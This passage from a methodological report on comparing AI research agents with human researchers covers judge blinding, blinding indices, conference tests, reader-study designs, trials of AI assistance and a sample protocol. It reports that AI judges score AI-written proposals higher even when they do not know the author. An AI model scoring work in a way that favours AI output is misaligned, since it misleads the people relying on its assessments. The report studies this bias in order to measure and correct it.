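| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The human reviewers' accuracy in telling AI plans from human ones ranged from 59% to 88%. They suspected AI when a plan was "too clean", cited nothing or had a timeline in round numbers, and suspected a person when they saw citations or odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". One reviewer guessed "AI" partly because they had "already selected two humans". The AI reviewers named much the same clues but made no mistakes.

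Some of the clues were in the content of the proposals rather than the writing style. In the one project whose proposals Liu and colleagues reproduce in full, the human plan calls the work an "internship" and allows 12 to 16 weeks for it, while the three AI plans allow between 12 and 20 months. Nobody had told the models how long the project should last, so the human and the models were partly answering different questions. Proofreading could not have hidden that difference.

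The equal averages from the human reviewers are weak evidence that the plans were equally good. There were only eight projects, the reviewers often disagreed, and they preferred the human plan in five. One very thin human plan, which scored 2.4, pulled the human average down. Liu and colleagues stress that the AI's lead was largest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95. But the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically makes it larger. With the spread of scores in this study, the correlation would be about −0.8 to −0.9 even if the quality of the human and AI plans were unrelated.

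### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

Both frontier models scored the AI proposals about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. The gap was 1.1 to 1.2 points for clarity and resource planning, and 0.6 to 0.75 for methods and feasibility. The rubric might explain part of the gap, because it rewards a neat structure and a full list of tools, which language models produce readily. But the human reviewers used the same rubric, and their scores showed no such gap.

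AI judges seem to prefer AI-written text even when they don't know who wrote it. Sonnet 4.6 failed to recognize a third of the AI proposals as AI-written and still scored AI texts half a point higher on average. When another OpenAI model scored the proposals before guessing their origin, the gap was a full point. Removing names therefore won't make an AI judge neutral, because it may prefer the writing itself. A judge from a different company may not help either, since both Claude and ChatGPT gave ChatGPT's proposals the highest marks.

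Evidence from real peer review is more reassuring. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from leading machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had substantial help from AI. On a ten-point scale, ICLR reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.34, and the difference between them, which would suggest favouritism, was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the original difference to AI-assisted reviews being lenient towards weak papers of all kinds, and to more of the AI-assisted papers being weak.

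In the physics study, the AI reviewers gave the human proposals almost exactly the scores that people gave them and were generous only to the AI proposals, so leniency towards weak work doesn't explain the result. Sharma and colleagues mostly looked at people who had used AI to help with a paper or a review, whereas in the physics study AI wrote entire proposals and scored them itself. A comparison of research agents with people is closer to the physics study.

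*LLM-REVal* (2025) also found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher. It asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers on matching topics, chosen because their scores differed most. People preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. The AI reviewers were probably less wrong about typical pairs, since these were the most extreme.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which AI judges also favoured well-known authors and elite institutions, so investigators should hide names and affiliations from them too.

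Before relying on an AI judge, investigators can have people score a sample of papers from each side and compare their scores with the judge's. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 scored human proposals 0.07 points higher than the human panel did, and AI proposals 0.96 points higher. Equal increases would not have affected the comparison, but these would have shifted it by 0.89 points in favor of the AI proposals, assuming that the human panel was right.

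### Editing the texts

Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to correct only the human proposals. Removing typos hides a clue to authorship and may raise the human scores. If AI judges favor AI phrasing, even a light edit might have raised those scores further, and the true preference for AI writing would then be larger than 0.9 points. The edit might also have left traces found only in the human texts. These effects are all probably small, because ChatGPT was told to change as little as possible. Still, Liu and colleagues could easily have corrected all 32 proposals the same way, and giving some reviewers the unedited versions would have shown how much the correction mattered.

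A more drastic option is to have one editor or model rewrite every paper in the same style. This removes many more clues, but it also removes real differences. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the original authors complained that the agents' papers were so dense and hedged that it was hard to tell what had been done. A good rewrite would have hidden that fault, which matters to anyone who has to use the research. Rewriting could also smooth over a gap in the argument or introduce a mistake.

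If investigators rewrite the papers, one group of judges can score the science from the rewritten versions and another can score clarity from the originals. Someone who knows the field should check that the rewriting kept the meaning of both the AI and the human papers. If a language model does the rewriting, the judges should be people, because every paper will then have the style that AI judges seem to like.

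A shared template is a milder remedy. It works best when it specifies what each paper must state, including the time and resources available, but does not prescribe the wording.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

The simplest way to test the blinding is to ask each judge, after they score a paper, to guess whether a person or an agent wrote it, say how confident they are and give their reason. In the physics study, reviewers guessed before scoring, which may have made the human reviewers think about authorship while they scored. Liu and colleagues checked for this effect with an AI reviewer, but that doesn't rule it out for people.

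*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) advises against offering "I don't know" as an answer, because how often people choose it depends heavily on how staff ask the question. In one heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. Requiring a guess and a confidence rating collects the same information more reliably.

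Their index is

blinding index = share of AI papers that judges call AI − share of human papers that judges call AI

Zero means the guesses are unrelated to the true author, and 1 means the judges always guess correctly. The four physicists made 96 guesses about AI proposals and 32 about human ones.

| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Share guessed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals | 76 | 20 | 0.79 |
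| Human proposals | 9 | 23 | 0.28 |

The index is 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51, about halfway between successful blinding (0) and complete failure (1). The standard 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.65, but the uncertainty is larger because the same four people made all the guesses. The index is 1 when either of the two frontier models guesses, and 0.67 when Sonnet 4.6 does. Sonnet recognised fewer AI texts than the people did, but its index is higher because it never mistook a human text for an AI one.

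Medical investigators more often use Bang's index, the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, calculated separately for each group. By a common rule of thumb, values between −0.2 and 0.2 indicate good blinding. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, caution that Bang's index suits studies with equal groups. Suppose a reviewer suspects that three quarters of the proposals are AI-written and guesses "AI" at random three quarters of the time. Bang's index would be 0.5 for the AI texts and −0.5 for the human ones, although the reviewer can't tell them apart. The simple index would correctly be zero.

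Blinding can work well when the output is short and technical. In the heart trial, Bang's index was below 0.1 for both the software and the sonographers. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, where senior radiologists reviewed material from either software or junior colleagues, the index was almost exactly zero. A research paper gives judges far more clues about whether a human or an AI wrote it.

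The index can be high even if nothing gave the author away. The CONSORT guide points out that patients who recover may guess that they got the real drug, so their correct guesses can reflect the drug's effect rather than a failure of blinding. Similarly, if judges expect people to do better research, and people do, the judges will often guess correctly from quality alone. Their stated reasons help distinguish such guesses from leaks. "The timeline is in round numbers" suggests a leak, while "the main experiment doesn't test the hypothesis" suggests that the judge guessed from quality.

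### From a failed blind to a biased score

Let b be the change in a paper's score when a judge believes that an AI wrote it. If b is the same for both sides' papers, the agent's average shifts by b times the share of its papers that judges call AI, and the human average shifts by b times the share of human papers that they call AI. Subtracting gives

bias in the agent's lead = b × blinding index

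If the four physicists took half a point off anything they thought was AI-written, the AI proposals would have lost about a quarter of a point relative to the human ones. Without that penalty, the AI proposals would have scored slightly higher than the human ones.

Investigators can look for an effect of judges' guesses about authorship on their scores by breaking the scores down by guessed author as well as by true author. In this invented example, judges give scores out of 10 to 100 papers by AI agents and 100 by human researchers.

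| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's papers | 5.0 (70 papers) | 6.0 (30 papers) | 5.3 |
| Researchers' papers | 5.0 (30 papers) | 6.0 (70 papers) | 5.7 |

The human researchers lead by 0.4 overall, but there is no difference among papers that the judges guessed had the same kind of author. Perhaps the judges took a point off papers they believed were AI-written, and the lead is entirely due to prejudice. The lead could also be real, if the judges guessed "human" whenever a paper was good. The table is consistent with both explanations.

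An experiment can measure b, the average difference in score between papers labelled "AI" and the same papers labelled "human". The investigators give each of some extra papers to several judges, and choose at random which judges see which label. This deceives the judges, so the experiment needs ethical approval and the investigators must explain the deception afterwards. The labelled papers must stay out of the main comparison.

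Breaking down the results by what the judges believed is more useful when the result holds whatever they believed. In the heart trial, cardiologists corrected the software's measurements less than the sonographers' in all three cases: by 3.6 points against 3.8 when they thought the software had done the work, 3.4 against 4.0 when they thought a sonographer had, and 1.9 against 3.6 when they weren't sure. Only the last difference was clearly larger than chance would produce, but prejudice for or against AI can hardly explain it, because the cardiologists weren't sure whose work they were correcting.

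### Sending AI papers to conferences

Conferences can serve as blind tests because reviewers don't know who wrote the papers, and the other submissions provide a human comparison. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) used an ICLR workshop this way. The system wrote three of the 43 submissions. One scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% and above the bar for acceptance. The other two scored below the bar. The organisers had given permission, and the researchers had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that was accepted.

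The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written and could decline to review them. This was fair to the reviewers, but people who dislike AI papers were probably the most likely to decline, which would leave a panel more favorable to those papers.

The accepted paper also had faults that the manuscript didn't reveal. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Blinding also can't make up for a quick review, and one of the reviewers who recommended acceptance chose a confidence rating that meant they quite likely hadn't understood central parts of the paper.

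Getting into a workshop is also easier, since workshops typically accept 60–80% of papers, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. At a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, about two out of three average human submissions would get in. The system's one out of three is therefore unremarkable, though three papers are too few to show that it was worse than people.

The system produced about 40 ideas, and people picked three of them. It then ran each of the three several times, and people chose the best manuscript from each set to submit. Yamada and colleagues are open about this and say they wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through review, not how often it would. But because of this selection, "one in three" is not the system's success rate, which would have to count the manuscripts that nobody submitted.

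A less open developer could also keep quiet about rejected papers, since these often stay private. People may help in ways that an acceptance doesn't show. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mentions Intology's system Zochi, which had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

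To make such a test informative, a developer can register every run with the organisers before it starts and report the outcome of each, including runs that never produced a paper. Human authors also discard weak work, but they decide for themselves which papers are good enough to submit. For the comparison to be fair, the agent would have to make that decision too.

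## AI working alone and AI working with researchers

People picked the ideas and the manuscripts for AI Scientist-v2, so its accepted paper doesn't show what the system could have done by itself. *Standalone performance* is how well an AI does alone, and *assisted performance* is how well people do when they work with it. Most comparisons of research agents measure standalone performance, while most reader studies measure assisted performance. A laboratory that plans to give agents to its staff needs to know assisted performance, which it can't work out from how well the agents and the staff do separately.

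### A worse agent can be a better assistant

Suppose 100 draft papers each contain one serious error, and a researcher working alone finds 70 of the errors. Agent A finds 80, including all 70 that the researcher finds. Agent B finds 60, but these include the 30 that the researcher misses.

When the two disagree, the result depends on what the researcher does about it. Let p be the share of the agent's extra finds that the researcher accepts. Let q be the share of the researcher's own extra finds that the researcher drops because the agent didn't report them. Then

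errors found together = 70 + p × (errors only the agent finds) − q × (errors only the researcher finds)

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent finds alone | 80 | 60 |
| Errors only the agent finds | 10 | 30 |
| Errors only the researcher finds | 0 | 40 |
| Found together if p = 50% and q = 10% | 75 | 81 |
| Found together if p = 50% and q = 40% | 75 | 69 |

A researcher who mostly sticks to their own findings does better with Agent B than with Agent A, even though Agent B is a much weaker checker. A researcher who defers to Agent B too readily does slightly worse than with no agent. With Agent A, the researcher does worse than Agent A would have done alone. Testing an agent on its own doesn't measure p or q.

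False alarms lower p. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists used an early program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The test set included 31 women whose cancers had surfaced after a normal screening result. The program marked the right place in 52% of these women. The radiologists identified 32% of the cancers without the program and 42% with it, still fewer than it had marked. They had good reason to ignore many of its marks, since it also marked 82% of the women without cancer.

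Even the rise from 32% to 42% may show only that the radiologists became more willing to call women back, rather than better at judging whom to call. All 19 called back more women when they used the program, and the share of healthy women called back rose from 17% to 24%. If the ROC curves follow the usual bell-curve model, the area under them is about 0.64 both with and without the program.

### Mammography software in the clinic

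The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammography in 1998, and an early clinical study was promising. Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* reports that radiologists at a centre in Texas screened 12,860 women, reading each mammogram alone before looking at the places the software had marked. They found 49 cancers. The radiologist and the software both spotted 32 of these, the radiologist alone spotted nine, and the radiologist noticed the other eight only because of the software. The software was no better than the radiologists, but it raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 because it missed different ones.

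In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with the software. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

Later studies of ordinary practice did not find the benefit. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. Those seven called back 32% more women and did 20% more biopsies, with no clear improvement in early detection. For each real cancer the software marked, radiologists considered about 2,000 false marks.

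*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result.

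Neither study assigned the software at random, and facilities that bought it may have differed from those that didn't. Lehman and colleagues could partly check for this, because 107 of the radiologists had worked both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but they cite a possible explanation from an earlier reader study, in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality if the software hadn't marked it. This corresponds to a high q in the example of the 100 papers.

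Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that studies like Fenton's understate the benefit because they compare different groups of women. In Levman's example, a screening centre detects 800 cancers a year and another 200 women are diagnosed after a normal mammogram, so measured sensitivity is 80%. The centre then installs software that catches 100 more cancers, which the next round of screening would otherwise have found. Measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 82%. But the centre was also missing about 100 such cancers a year before it had the software, and the 80% figure leaves them out. Counting them lowers the earlier sensitivity to 800 out of 1,100, or 73%, so the improvement is nine points instead of two.

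This is a fair criticism of sensitivity as a measure, but it doesn't show that the software helps. Levman recommends looking at how many cancers a centre detects soon after it adopts the technology. In Fenton's study, facilities had used the software for 18 months on average, and the detection rate went from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. That estimate is imprecise, but Lehman's much larger study found no increase either.

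Studies of research assistants could have the same problem. If an agent helps people notice flaws that nobody else would have noticed, a study that counts only known flaws will miss that benefit. Investigators can avoid this by planting errors, so that they know how many there are to find.

How good the software looked also depended on what it was compared with. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, though the single reader called back slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Using one reader with the software could save much of radiologists' time. But no group had a single reader without the software, so the trial can't show how much the software contributed.

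### When people misuse good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), about 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI alone was more accurate than nearly two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

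The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they mistakenly treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Suppose that one patient in ten has pneumonia, and that a shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. The radiologist sees the shadow, and the probability of pneumonia rises to 31%. The AI then reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. Its report adds no evidence, but a radiologist who counts it as a second, independent sign of the same strength will arrive at 64%. A researcher could double-count evidence in the same way when an agent agrees with their interpretation of a faulty log.

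Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work on it together.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, which achieved better results than the older software had, used AI partly to divide up the work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening in the AI group required 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers.

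*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women after two years of follow-up. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which screening may have missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
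| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the trial passed narrowly. It doesn't establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes an 18% increase, although Lund University presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers.

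The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, judging from the published percentages. That is 76 more cancers found with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, and some might never have harmed anyone. Longer follow-up would help show how many women benefited from earlier detection.

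MASAI is much stronger evidence than the early studies of mammography software because it randomly assigned real patients and followed them up. It compared two whole ways of running a screening service, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from that of its risk scores, but a hospital deciding whether to change its service doesn't need to separate them. A laboratory could similarly compare two ways of running a research team, as long as it describes them precisely enough for others to copy.

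### Designs for measuring assistance

In a *sequential* study, like the one in Texas, a reader gives an opinion, then sees the AI's output and may revise it. This design is cheaper than most, and each reader serves as their own control. But readers also get a second look at the case, which might improve their opinion even without the AI. The FDA also warns that readers may report too little the first time because they know help is coming. It suggests choosing some cases at random to be read only without the AI, and not telling readers which ones until they have given a first opinion.

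The alternative is *independent reading*, in which readers work with and without the AI in separate sessions, with a *washout period* between them so that they forget the cases. If everyone reads unaided first, the aided readings also benefit from practice. In a *crossover* design, readers use the AI for half of the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second, so that any effect of the session cancels out. The breast ultrasound study described at the start used this design.

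In a study with *parallel groups*, each reader or patient is randomly assigned to one condition and stays in it. Nothing carries over from one condition to the other, but the groups may differ by chance, so the study needs more people.

Reader studies vary in how carefully they control for memory. Of the 34 studies of AI assistance that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, four had no washout period and another four didn't say how they handled the problem. Most of the others had washout periods of between a week and six months. Pooling the results, Zhao and colleagues found that AI raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. These gains are encouraging, but as with the early laboratory studies of mammography software, they may not carry over to clinical practice.

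Researchers can't forget a problem they have solved, but some of the designs can still work.

| Design | Can it work for research? |
|---|---|
| Sequential | For short judgements, such as reviewing a proposal |
| Same task twice, with a washout | No |
| Crossover using different tasks | Yes, if skills learned with the AI don't carry over much |
| Parallel groups | Yes, with enough researchers |

A sequential study of a whole project would need a control group that gets the same extra time without an agent. Even then, it would measure only how much an agent helps when it joins late, after a researcher has settled on an approach.

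A crossover with different tasks is more precise than parallel groups. Suppose 24 researchers each do two tasks. As in the earlier worked example, skill has a standard deviation of 0.2, and researcher-by-task variation and noise have one of 0.3. In the crossover, everyone does one task with an agent and one without. Each task appears equally often in both conditions, so skill and difficulty cancel, leaving

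variance = 2 × 0.3² ÷ 24 = 0.0075, or a standard error of 0.09

With parallel groups, 12 researchers do both tasks with an agent and 12 do both without, so differences in skill no longer cancel:

variance = 2 × (0.2² + 0.3² ÷ 2) ÷ 12 = 0.0142, or a standard error of 0.12

The parallel study would need about 45 researchers to match the crossover. (Both calculations assume that the agent helps everyone equally on every task. If it doesn't, both standard errors are larger.)

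Parallel groups are safer than a crossover if researchers learn something from the agent that they can use without it. Someone who has watched an agent test an idea on a small model first may do the same when working alone, which makes the agent look less useful. Randomizing the order of the conditions in a crossover makes it possible to check whether unaided work is better when it comes second, but a small study will often miss the difference.

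### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR (2026) describes two trials that randomized tasks instead of people. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and the investigators randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised both the 16 developers and the investigators, according to Fortune. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Investigators therefore can't measure how much AI helps just by asking the people who use it.

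The second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither reduction is statistically significant, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

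The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

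Holding back a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI would reduce the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 48%. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the measured saving will be 5%.

This may have affected the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and leaving out large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown applies to the tasks that developers were willing to submit. AI may have slowed developers less, or even sped them up, on the tasks they left out.

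Random assignment didn't solve these problems because they arose before it, and other problems arose afterwards. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If people abandon their slowest unaided tasks, unaided work will look faster than it is. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task because they had it, and comparing hours doesn't measure either effect.

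Randomizing developers instead of tasks would give them less reason to hold tasks back. But more people would refuse to take part if they risked going without AI for the whole study, and METR notes that this design is also less precise. Another option is for the investigators to set the tasks, as in the earlier experiment with the fine-tuning script. This prevents participants from choosing tasks, but it also means they can't rely on years of experience with their own code, which may be what makes AI less useful to them. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

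### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to parallel groups that worked either with language models or with the internet alone. Models already did well on written biology tests, and the study examined whether they could also help beginners do practical work.

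The main outcome was whether participants completed a core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with AI did, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. These percentages correspond to about four and five people, too few to conclude that AI made no difference. On a single, easier task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

The trial shows that good test scores don't guarantee a large practical benefit for beginners. It used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current models would help. Experienced biologists might also have benefited more, because they would have known which advice to ignore.

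### Twenty-nine teams and several AI systems

AgentDS, a data science competition, comes closer to comparing agents working alone with people working with AI. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how 29 teams spent ten days in October 2025 on 17 problems from six industries, such as predicting how long food will keep. The teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards, Luo and colleagues ran AI systems on the same problems and worked out where each would have ranked.

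The best system, a data analysis agent called MorphMind, would have come 9th, and Claude Code 10th. Of the six other systems, four would have come 11th and two 14th. Five of those six were models that wrote a single program for each problem without seeing any results. Luo and colleagues conclude that humans working with AI outperform both humans alone and AI alone.

The competition can't support half of that conclusion, because it had no teams working without AI. The other half is uncertain because the agents and the teams worked under such different conditions. The agents had ten minutes per problem, less than three hours in all, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 scored submissions per problem. The problems also put AI at a disadvantage, since Luo and colleagues designed them so that standard methods would do badly without specialist knowledge. On the other hand, the agents ran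 on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't available to the teams during the competition.

The scoring favoured the AI systems. A team's score on each problem depended on its rank among the teams that submitted a solution, and a team that skipped a problem got zero. A team that came first on every problem in one industry and skipped the other five industries would have scored 0.167 overall, more than the median team's 0.156. Most teams evidently skipped many problems. MorphMind scored 0.510, so on average it ranked about halfway up the teams that submitted a solution. The best team scored 0.860.

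The teams' own reports suggest what people can contribute. Several teams started with fully autonomous agents but switched to directing the AI themselves. They decided, for example, which medical thresholds to build into a model and when to reject a model with a high validation score because it seemed to be overfitting. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the value of these contributions in a controlled experiment. They could do so by running the same agents for ten days, with and without a person directing them.

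### Three arms

Each of these studies lacks a group that would have helped explain its result. METR's trials and the biology trial had no AI-only group, and AgentDS had no group of people working without AI. A *three-arm design* includes researchers alone, agents alone and researchers working with agents, all on the same tasks. Investigators randomly assign researchers to the two arms that include people.

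Let H, A and B be the average scores of the humans alone, the agents alone and both together. Then

- B − H is how much agents help researchers.
- B − A is how much researchers add to agents.
- B − (the larger of H and A) is how much working together adds to the better option.

Suppose researchers working alone score 50, agents working alone score 62, and the two working together score 58. A typical study of assistance would report only that the agents raised the researchers' score by eight points. But the researchers also lowered the agents' score by four points, perhaps by overruling good decisions. On tasks like these, the laboratory would get better results by letting the agents work alone.

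*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to do well when people were better than the AI and badly when the AI was better. They also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

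Those experiments predate research agents, and in most of them the AI supplied a prediction or a draft. Some later results fit the same pattern. For example, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did no better when they started from human ideas. AgentDS points the other way, though its comparison may be weak evidence. The balance probably changes as agents improve, because a researcher who could correct most of an agent's mistakes in 2025 may now find fewer to correct and be more likely to overrule the agent wrongly. A laboratory therefore needs to repeat the comparison with new models.

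The combined arm also costs more than either of the others because it includes both a researcher and an agent. At $150 an hour, 40 hours of a researcher's time costs $6,000, which would buy about 270 more agent-hours at the $22 rate in Wen and colleagues' study. To find out whether the researcher is worth the money, the investigators can give some of the agents working alone an extra $6,000. Similarly, researchers working alone could get extra computing power worth as much as the agent costs.

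"Working together" also needs a definition. A researcher might choose the question and leave the rest to the agent, approve each experiment before it runs, or only check the final paper. These arrangements use different skills and could give very different results. A study that lets each researcher choose the arrangement measures how people currently use agents, while a study that prescribes one measures how well that arrangement works, provided people follow it. MASAI prescribed an arrangement, with rules for how many radiologists read each mammogram.

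### Fewer researchers work without AI

In a three-arm study, the arm with researchers alone is becoming the hardest to run. Some developers in METR's study were unwilling to work without AI on half their tasks, and this arm would ask people to work without it on all of them. Those who agree may be unusually sceptical of AI or unusually good at working without it.

People who do agree may also be out of practice. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If researchers have relied on agents for a year, they may do worse without them than they once did, and B − H will partly measure lost practice. A few days of unaided work before the study would help, but probably wouldn't restore every skill.

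Whether this matters depends on what the study is trying to estimate. To compare agents with human ability, investigators need people working without AI, even if nobody works that way any more. They can pay well, keep the tasks short and choose them themselves. They should also publish how many people they invited, how many refused and why. It would help to have those who refused do the same tasks with AI. If their results are much better than those of the participants who used AI, the study has probably lost some of the people whom AI helps most.

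For a laboratory deciding whether to buy a new agent, the relevant comparison is with researchers using their current tools, because they will have some kind of AI either way. Drug companies often do the same when they test a new drug against the standard treatment. This comparison makes recruitment much easier, but the tools change every few months, so a result from March may be hard to compare with one from October.

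One solution is to give the control group the same older assistant in every study. The assistant should have downloadable weights, since a company can withdraw or change a model that runs on its own servers. Investigators could then track progress from one study to the next. They could also occasionally include a small group without any AI to check how much the older assistant contributes.

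## A full study protocol with numbers

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its agent is non-inferior to qualified researchers on one-week alignment projects. The numbers here are illustrative, but a real laboratory would have to make the same choices. The study compares the agent alone with researchers alone, so it would need a third arm to measure how well they work together.

| Part of the study | The laboratory's choice |
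|---|---|
| Estimand | Average difference in score between one agent run and one researcher's attempt, across the one-week alignment projects that five organisations plan to start next year |
| Researchers | Two or more years in alignment research and a paper in the task's area; no part in building the agent, the tasks or the study |
| Tasks | A random sample from the five organisations' lists, with a published count of the projects that had to be left out |
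| Assignment | A computer picks each researcher's task at random within their area and reveals it only after they enrol |
| Budget for both sides | Seven days and 100 GPU-hours |
| Researchers' time and tools | Two days of reading, then 40 hours of work, with one older open-weight coding assistant |
| Agent | One named version with fixed settings, up to $3,000 in model charges per run, four runs per task, all of which count |
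| Judges | Three per paper, blinded, from neither side, with a different panel for each task |
| Blinding check | Judges guess the author after scoring, and the laboratory reports the blinding index |
| Primary outcome | The judges' average score, where 0 is no better than the starting code and 1 is an excellent solution |
| Margin | 0.25 |
| Main analysis | One-sided test with a 5% error rate |

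Eligibility rules can exclude people for knowing too much as well as too little. *AI Assisted Reader Evaluation in Acute CT Head Interpretation (AI-REACT)*, by Fu, Novak and colleagues, describes a British reader study of software that looks for bleeding, fractures and other urgent findings in head scans. The study required readers to review such scans in their normal work but excluded neuroradiologists because they are more expert than the software's intended users. For the same reason, the laboratory excludes anyone who has already worked on the exact question in a task.

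To keep to "one named version", the laboratory fixes the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting along with the model, because the same model can perform differently under different settings. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at different settings in TasteVal, its results improved the longer it was allowed to think. Making it keep thinking while its experiments ran raised its compute multiplier by an estimated 38% and cost 53% more money, but the estimate's uncertainty interval included no gain.

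The margin comes from a pilot in which researchers scored 0.6 on average, with a lower bound of 0.5. The laboratory decides that the agent must keep at least half of that lower bound, which sets the margin at 0.25. This is still generous, because an agent could pass while falling short of researchers by nearly a quarter of the distance between the starting code and an excellent solution.

### Refusals, dropouts and invalid runs

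The laboratory writes down in advance what it will do when an attempt goes wrong.

- If the agent refuses a task, that run scores zero.
- If a researcher leaves before seeing the task, the next volunteer takes the place. If a researcher leaves later, the judges score the last saved version, or the laboratory enters a zero if there is nothing to score.
- If an attempt breaks the task's rules, the judges score the last version that didn't. If there is none, it gets a zero.
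- If equipment fails, staff restart the attempt from the last saved version, whichever side it belongs to, before anyone has seen a score.

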